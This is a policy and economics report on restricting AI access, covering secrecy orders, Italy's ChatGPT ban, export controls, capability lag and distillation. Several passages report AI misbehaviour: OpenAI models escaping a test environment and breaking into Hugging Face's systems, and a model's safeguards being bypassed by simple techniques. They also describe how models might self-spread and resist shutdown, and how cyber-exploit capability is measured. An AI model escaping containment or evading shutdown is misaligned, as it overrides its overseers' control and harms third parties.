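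Gross tested whether the inventions stayed secret by tracing 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Before 1945, other patents and published books used the words from secret patents no more than the words from ordinary ones. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. The orders therefore seem to have kept the inventions out of print, but the government was also classifying whole research projects at the time, so the orders may explain only part of the effect. Word use in publications is also not a measure of what enemy scientists knew. Radar, for example, was among the most heavily restricted fields, but Germany had developed its own radar before the war.

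Secrecy delayed commercial use, at least at Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10 per cent of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the company's product catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Secrecy also held back inventions that would have built on the hidden ones. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after Gross adjusted for the same difference among ordinary patents. The gap came mostly from citations in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, which suggests that a generation of inventions was missing but the ideas were not permanently lost. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so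 citation counts miss any earlier follow-on work. Gross therefore also counted how often later patents reused new words from the titles of secret ones, and found a similar pattern.

Firms that had more of their patent applications made secret were less likely to patent in the same fields after the war, even in the late 1950s. The drop was largest among small firms and those without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, though Gross thinks this is less likely because large firms would then have reacted more strongly.

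For government contractors, he found no detectable loss of follow-on invention. Contractors could ask permission to share secret work with military suppliers, and they had a customer for it. Secrecy may therefore do less harm when most of the people who can use an invention already belong to one government-run network. A general AI method has far more potential users outside any such network, so wartime contractors are probably a poor guide to the harm from hiding it. Secrecy orders are also much rarer in peacetime than in wartime. The Patent Office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications.

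### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses until 28 April. Economists could treat the ban as a natural experiment because hardly anyone expected it and it was not a response to anything Italian programmers or companies had done. The ban covered one hosted service, four months after its launch, when far fewer people depended on AI than do now.

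The first estimate came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. That figure covered only releases, the finished versions of programs that users post for download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of posting a release on a given day fell from about 2.4 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change.

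A year later the two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced Italian users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down, or it may have distracted them. Experienced users resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. The study judged experience by the age of a person's GitHub account, which is a rough guide, and it covered only four working days after the ban.

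*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, estimated that the productivity of Italian users fell by 8.7 per cent just after the ban. This differs from the other studies' estimates, which suggests that the results depend heavily on which programmers and kinds of work researchers count. None of these estimates supports a claim that losing ChatGPT halved programmers' output.

Italian programmers also had easy ways round the ban. On its first working day, Google's index of searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. People who search for a VPN do not necessarily use one, and nobody could link these figures to individual programmers. If many programmers evaded the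 ban, the studies underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

Programmers could also use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI technology and stayed available in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google did not launch it in the European Union until July. A ban on the underlying model would have removed both ChatGPT and Copilot, but the authority had blocked only ChatGPT.

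Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of 228 similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and professional services, lost about 9 per cent of their value relative to less exposed Italian companies, after allowing for the same difference among the other European companies. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly, perhaps because the ban protected some established companies from new competitors.

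A 9 per cent fall in the exposed shares is large for a month without ChatGPT. The shares had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have lost confidence in how Italy would regulate AI in the long run. If so, the fall reflects fear of future rules as well as the value of access. They checked that the same industries had not reacted this way to bad news about Italy's government debt in 2022, but this cannot separate the fear of future rules from the value of access.

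The published version of the research, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. It compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so changes in the companies should affect both groups. During the ban, the Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text, and the analysts issued fewer and less accurate earnings forecasts.

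The analysts' response suggests that blocking a hosted service restricts some users much more than others. Many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, but a programmer at home can install one in minutes. A government may therefore be able to stop banks and large companies from using a foreign model with a fairly crude block, even if it barely inconveniences a determined individual.

### The models restricted in 2026

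In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model from everyone, which let economists study a ban that users could not evade with a VPN. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the 19-day suspension to study the pull requests, or proposed code changes, of people who program with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many users moved to Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that scored 69.2 per cent on a test of difficult programming tasks, compared with 80.0 per cent for Fable 5. According to the paper, Fable 5's higher score did not translate into more completed work.

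This design is stronger than most because another event could explain the result only if it affected Fable 5 users alone, began on 12 June and ended on 1 July. However, users who switched models may also have faced different speeds and usage limits, and Opus 4.8 may have slowed down as more people began using it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have reorganised their work around it. Pull request counts are also a poor measure of performance on rare, difficult tasks, such as finding the software flaws that worried the government.

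The suspension did little harm partly because customers kept the same coding tool and could switch to a slightly weaker Anthropic model. The finding would not apply to a customer who lost all of Anthropic's models, or to a firm whose software worked only with the withdrawn model.

Researchers can also study selective release by comparing firms that received a capability with everyone who did not. From spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing to help them find flaws in important software before attackers did. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that firms with access published more information about flaws, with no detectable fall in quality. Independent researchers who search the same firms' code for rewards had no access, and had to compete with the firms' own teams, which were using Mythos.

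The study found no sign that Chinese disclosures of software flaws changed around the launch. That fits other evidence that the Chinese models available at the time were worse than Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, so access control may have preserved an advantage for a few months. But a Chinese team that found a valuable flaw might well keep it quiet, in which case it would not appear in disclosure records. The firms that received Mythos were also not a random sample, because the programme was meant for organisations that defend important systems.

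### What export controls cost American suppliers

When the US government puts a Chinese company on one of its export control lists, the company's American suppliers lose about 2.5 per cent of their share value, according to *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York study covered 156 American suppliers from 2010 to 2022. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each, or about $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to the listed companies. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

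American suppliers affected by the export controls ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. The suppliers may have feared being held liable if these customers resold goods to a listed company. Over the next three years they did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in allied countries.

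Share prices depend on what investors expect, so the $130 billion partly reflects fears of further controls or Chinese retaliation, some of which may never have come true. The customer data come largely from company filings, news reports and websites. A supplier that kept selling legally to a Chinese firm might have become less willing to publicize the sales, which would make the break look larger than it was.

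*Back & Forth 5*, an exchange published by the Washington research institute CSIS, replies to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's authors. It accepts that controls reduce American firms' sales but argues that their position relative to competitors matters more. It sees the real danger as foreign suppliers filling the gap and helping China reach the frontier anyway. Crosignani and colleagues found evidence of such substitution, as non-American firms that already supplied the listed companies increased their revenues and the listed companies found new suppliers within China.

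When a government tries to restrict access to AI, the number of alternative suppliers outside its reach matters at least as much as the size of its domestic industry. A supplier with no foreign rivals could lose as much revenue from a restriction as one with many, but the restriction would block more access.

### How Chinese firms responded

The best evidence on Chinese innovation comes from a much older control. In 2007 the United States began requiring licences to export certain civilian products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The government had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18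 dropped categories.

The controls reduced access. Affected firms' purchases of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent in value, and their purchases from all foreign countries together fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. This result differs somewhat from that of the New York Fed study, perhaps because that study tracked named companies and their suppliers, while Liu and colleagues tracked particular products.

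Affected firms then spent more on research and applied for more patents. So did the Chinese firms that made the controlled products, but in a narrower way:

| Change relative to comparison firms | Chinese importers of controlled products | Chinese suppliers of those products |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | +49.1% | No significant change |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% | +361% |
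| Other patent applications | +41.6% | No significant change |

The 361 per cent increase took suppliers from a very low level, roughly one related application a year for every 50 firms, to one for every 11. The importers' patents covered many subjects besides the missing products, so much of their research may have gone into finding ways to do without those products.

Although the importers patented more, their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison firms. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in productivity. The controls could have slowed production for several years while also making China better able to produce substitutes later.

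The main weakness is that officials considered military usefulness, the scale of American exports and whether other countries sold the same goods when they chose the 18 exempt categories, and any of these could be related to how fast Chinese firms were already innovating. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on their earlier size, growth and research, the increase in patents remained but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A second method gave similar but much less certain estimates. The results for suppliers are even less reliable, because the researchers had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. Suppliers that had innovated successfully by then were more likely to appear in those records.

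The suppliers' response fits the economic argument that restricting a widely used technology creates a market for substitutes. However, Liu and colleagues did not test whether suppliers innovated more when a product had more users, which would have been a more direct test of the effect of architecture.

Other countries' restrictions have had similar effects, according to two studies cited by Liu and colleagues. Juhász (2018) found that the blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars encouraged French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning. Alfaro and colleagues (2025) studied China's 2010 decision to cut exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Industries around the world that depended on these metals responded with new inventions, and other suppliers increased production.

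## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

Testers can measure fairly directly how long a new AI capability stays with its first developer, because they can give every model the same problems. The usual measure is capability lag, the time from when a capability first appears in a leading model to when it appears in models that others can obtain. Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

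### From test scores to months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall score, 368.

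Lags measured on release day make open-weight models look closer than they usually are, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on its release day and Ergo was 175 days behind. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

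Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of general capability, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, while its earlier analysis found three. The scores behind these averages are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between two closed models from November 2025, so it seems to have been about five months behind. But its confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, extends from below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, to above that of GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the error probably affects all the models alike, which would make their order more reliable than their scores.

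Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do, using data from the independent evaluator METR. A model's task length is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the task length of closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. Open models were therefore about 4.4 months behind, the time closed models took to improve by a factor of 1.74 (5.5 × log₂(1.74)). Open models were improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a few new releases could change either trend.

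### Why the answer depends on the test

Estimates of how far one model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, lags behind closed models range from two to eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it in April 2026 on nine tests that CAISI had committed to in advance, including two that are not public, and found a lag of about eight months (CAISI, 2026). On the test results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was roughly level with closed models about two months old. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

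CAISI combined its tests with a version of item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

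A single ability score hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro got 90 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96 per cent, but on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, it got 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. The science test had become too easy to separate the models much. Because tests become too easy as models improve, the research firm SemiAnalysis used different ones for different periods in its history of open models, which makes it harder to compare the lag in one period with the lag in another.

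Open models generally lag further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models do better on those questions than on new ones. Developers of closed models can do this too, so it explains the difference only if developers of open models do it more.

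Testers disagree about whether open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general abilities. Epoch's figures suggest that they do. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. But CAISI (2026) found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than in general abilities for the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. Its general abilities matched those of a model from December 2025, and its cyber abilities matched those of a model from February 2026.

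The lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on the length of the cyber task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and a long simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated attack. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, and by December 2026 it thought the newer, shorter gap had broadly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model whose weights came out in November with a closed model from June.

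### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

An average lag can hide an ability that a model lacks entirely. AISI and CAISI found an example when they jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program, to reading and changing its memory, to running any code the attacker wants.

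*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, full code execution, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20. If the flaws in those tasks are typical, Kimi K3's true rate of reaching full code execution could be as high as about 7 per cent, still far below that of the closed models.

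In the other main test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to tell how often Kimi K3 would succeed, but its one success shows that a model whose weights Moonshot was about to publish could complete the attack.

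AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, so the model's overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had made sure a way in existed.

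*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that by September another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build complete cyberattacks without human help. This was about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of with this ability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found that the model was dangerous. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

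A few months' delay can still be useful. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The benefit depends on how many of those flaws the software's owners fixed before then.

### Why running a model takes so few chips

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training has to process an enormous amount of data within a few months, so developers divide the work among many chips. Running one copy mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights, which take up about one terabyte for the top open models. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold them with a little room to spare.

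An attacker may need to run only one copy of a model, which takes far fewer chips than running many copies at once for millions of customers. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

This difference makes training much easier to restrict than use. A government trying to prevent training can look for a small number of very large data centres. To stop people running a model they already have, it would have to watch everyone who owns or rents a single powerful server.

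### How fast the computing requirement falls

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites studies that put the fall at anywhere from 3 to 60 times a year. Let C₀ be the computing that a capability needs today, C₁ the computing that a follower has, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement is C₀ divided by g to the power t. The follower can train the model when this equals C₁, which gives

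t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(g)

For a follower with a hundredth of the necessary computing, t is 4.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.2 years, if the requirement falls threefold a year. If it falls 60-fold a year, t is 4.6 ÷ 4.1, or about 1.1 years. The last row of the table shows how long it would take for a model's requirement to fall from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 16, the limit for unmonitored clusters in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed.

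| Fall in computing needed | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 6,250-fold (100,000 H100s to 16) | 8 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |

A limit equivalent to 16 H100s could therefore work for most of a decade or fail within about two years. The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady rate, that the follower learns the new methods, and that those methods work as well in small training runs as in large ones. The proposed treaty would restrict research in order to reduce g.

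Epoch's data on individual models suggest that followers sometimes need even less computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after training that used roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Even if the computing needed for a given score fell 60-fold a year, it would fall only sevenfold in that time. However, Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and OpenAI may have used its computing less efficiently than it could have. Moonshot may also have saved computing by learning from other companies' models.

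### Why the leader may stay ahead

The formula gives the time a follower needs to reach a fixed target, but the leader can use the same efficiency gains to train a better model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. They also report that the amount added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

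Suppose a leader has seven times as much computing power as a follower, and each year both multiply their computing power by 2.5 and become three times as efficient. The follower reaches the leader's present position after ln(7)/ln(7.5) years, or just under a year. By then the leader has advanced by the same factor and is still almost a year ahead. If efficiency instead increases 60-fold each year, the lag shrinks to less than five months, but the leader still has seven times the follower's effective computing power. A short lag during fast progress can therefore accompany a large difference in ability. National totals are only a rough guide, since no single developer controls all of its country's chips.

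The leading developers also have more money and more users. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training the most advanced models grows two to three and a half times a year, and fewer and fewer organisations can afford it. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks that people will pay for. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that closed developers could gain a clear technical advantage, possibly by training their models directly on users' feedback. When a model runs on other people's computers, its developer usually does not see how they use it.

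How much a lasting lead helps a government depends on the danger it is worried about. Once any available model is good enough to write an attack on today's browsers, a criminal can use it, and it makes little difference that the leader has a better one. The lead is more valuable when two sides compete directly, for example when defenders use the stronger model to find flaws before attackers do.

### Distillation as a leak through permitted use

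A customer can distil some of a hosted model's ability into another model by training it on the hosted model's answers. This doesn't require breaking into anything, and each request may look like ordinary use. OpenAI charged $4.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for output from GPT-5.4 mini, so 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $2,250. A leading model would cost more, but even ten times that amount would be small for an AI developer.

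On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

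Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation contributed to China's progress. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts suit those who gave them, because American restrictions on access could restore much of the lead if copying is the main cause, while the Chinese companies would prefer credit for their own research.

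Lag figures cannot show whether a company distilled a model or developed it independently, because either kind could get the same score. A model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses might be more informative. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's poor results at writing exploits. This would make sense if American providers blocked most requests for attack code, leaving few examples for a distilled model to learn from. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit that explanation well, since on CAISI's tests it was closer to the leaders in cybersecurity than in general ability.

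Raschka's figures are also ambiguous. The best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in December, despite America's much greater supply of chips. Distillation may explain this gap, but the American companies with the strongest models also have a commercial reason to keep them closed. A more convincing test would compare similar models that one developer trained with and without a rival's outputs, but the companies accused of distillation have little reason to publish such a comparison.

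### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still slow or stop AI development everywhere if they decided it had become too dangerous. He assumes an agreement, based on the one Scher and colleagues proposed, that bans training above a certain amount of computing. He then describes 15 pathways, in four groups, by which such restraint could become much harder or impossible.

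Governments might be unable to find the AI chips that people already own, especially after smuggling or secret stockpiling. They might also lose track of new production, or chip owners might learn to deceive the monitoring equipment. Researchers have measured some of this. Most AI computing is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. A new manufacturing method could remove the need for huge factories, though Barnett calls this speculative and does not expect it soon.

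A limit on training could also lose its effect while the hardware controls still worked. The fall in the computing needed for training is the best measured of all the pathways, although estimates of it differ twentyfold. Developers might also train one model across many small sites linked by the internet. AI companies have published efficient methods for this, but it is still conjecture that anyone could use them to train a dangerous model on small, hidden clusters. The arrival of a completely new approach that needs far less computing is also conjecture. Barnett adds that governments might fail to enforce limits on research, particularly if AI systems could do the research themselves.

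The third group begins when somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's definition includes both models that could cause a catastrophe directly and models that could help to build a dangerous successor. Other governments could not be sure that the developer had deleted every copy, because ordinary training today spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves earlier versions along the way. Any estimate of how soon a model will be that dangerous, by contrast, is a forecast.

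The danger would increase if the developer released the model, or if the model could spread without human help. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about the second possibility. OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to poor containment and argue that the models were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them. To spread by itself, a model would also have to obtain computing power, copy its weights to new machines and survive attempts to shut it down.

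Barnett's remaining pathways are political. People may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against limits, states may refuse inspections or fail to punish violations, and relations between the major powers may worsen. These are judgements about how people will behave, and the precedents are mixed. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons despite deep mistrust.

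Barnett rates five of the 15 pathways as almost impossible to reverse: falling computing requirements, new approaches to AI, and the development, release and independent spread of dangerous models. Of these, only the fall in computing requirements has a measured rate. He acknowledges that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, partly because test results are hard to translate into levels of risk, and he concludes that governments should act early. He expects early measures such as tracking chips to cost relatively little but does not estimate how much.

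## Export controls on AI chips and model weights

Chips are the easiest part of AI for a government to restrict because they are physical, expensive and countable, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A server with eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips weighs about 130 kilograms and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The weights of a model trained on thousands of such servers fit on a portable drive, and a thief can copy them without removing the originals.

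### Where the chips come from

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, printing their circuits with machines from ASML, a Dutch firm that is the only maker of the most advanced machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Once the processor and memory are packaged together, companies such as Dell and Super Micro build them into servers, which they sell to data centres.

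Chipmaking equipment also comes mainly from three countries. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, put the American share of the market at 47 per cent, Japan's at 30 per cent and the Netherlands' at 17 per cent. Only a few dozen of the most advanced lithography machines were made each year, at $116 million each.

The United States can restrict a chip that a Taiwanese company makes with a Dutch machine. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools, which advanced chip factories use. Officials can therefore control the supply by dealing with a handful of companies.

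### The rules of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, computers containing those chips and the equipment to make the chips to China. It wanted to stop Chinese military and intelligence services from using AI for tasks such as weapons design and surveillance, and it believed even small numbers of chips could help them.

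The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and were legal to sell to China. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap the following October by dropping the test of connection speed. The main test became a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence. The threshold is 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area, because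 a maker could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

The 2023 rule also covered more countries and applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fall just under the new limits, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*.

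In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and some chip-design software to its export controls. These additions were aimed at China's own chip production. Memory was included because a Chinese company that could make good processors would still need memory for them.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The American supercomputer rules of the 1990s limited the speed of each machine but not how many machines a buyer could combine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week, limited totals as well. It sorted the world into three tiers:

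- **Close partners.** Companies based in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
- **Countries of concern.** The bureau would normally refuse licences for China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.
- **Everyone else.** Each country had a limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The limit could double if its government promised to protect the chips.

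Data centre companies in the last tier that met strict security conditions could apply for a separate, much larger allowance. The allowance for each company in each country rose from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep such companies about 12 months behind the largest training clusters.

The framework also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau would normally refuse a licence, though companies based in the partner countries could qualify for an exception if they protected the weights. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. The bureau was this strict because a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's full abilities.

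Open-weight models were exempt. The bureau knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and thought the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. It also placed no new restrictions on using a hosted model from abroad. The control therefore applied only to closed weights, which their owners already had strong commercial reasons to guard, and its main practical effect would have been to limit where American companies could store them.

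The bureau acknowledged that computing power was also an imperfect way to identify dangerous models. GPT-5 would have fallen below the threshold, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

The control on model weights was never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the framework, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The bureau formally rescinded most of the framework in November 2026 and deleted the entry for model weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

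### Sales to China and rented chips

The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 to China in spring 2025, lifted the restriction that summer, and in December 2025 allowed sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such sales with a case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. Chips also had to pass through an American testing laboratory, which let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains.

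Some researchers estimated that this policy would let Chinese companies buy nearly a million H200s. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. Beijing had been pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, so American permission alone did not determine how many H200s they bought.

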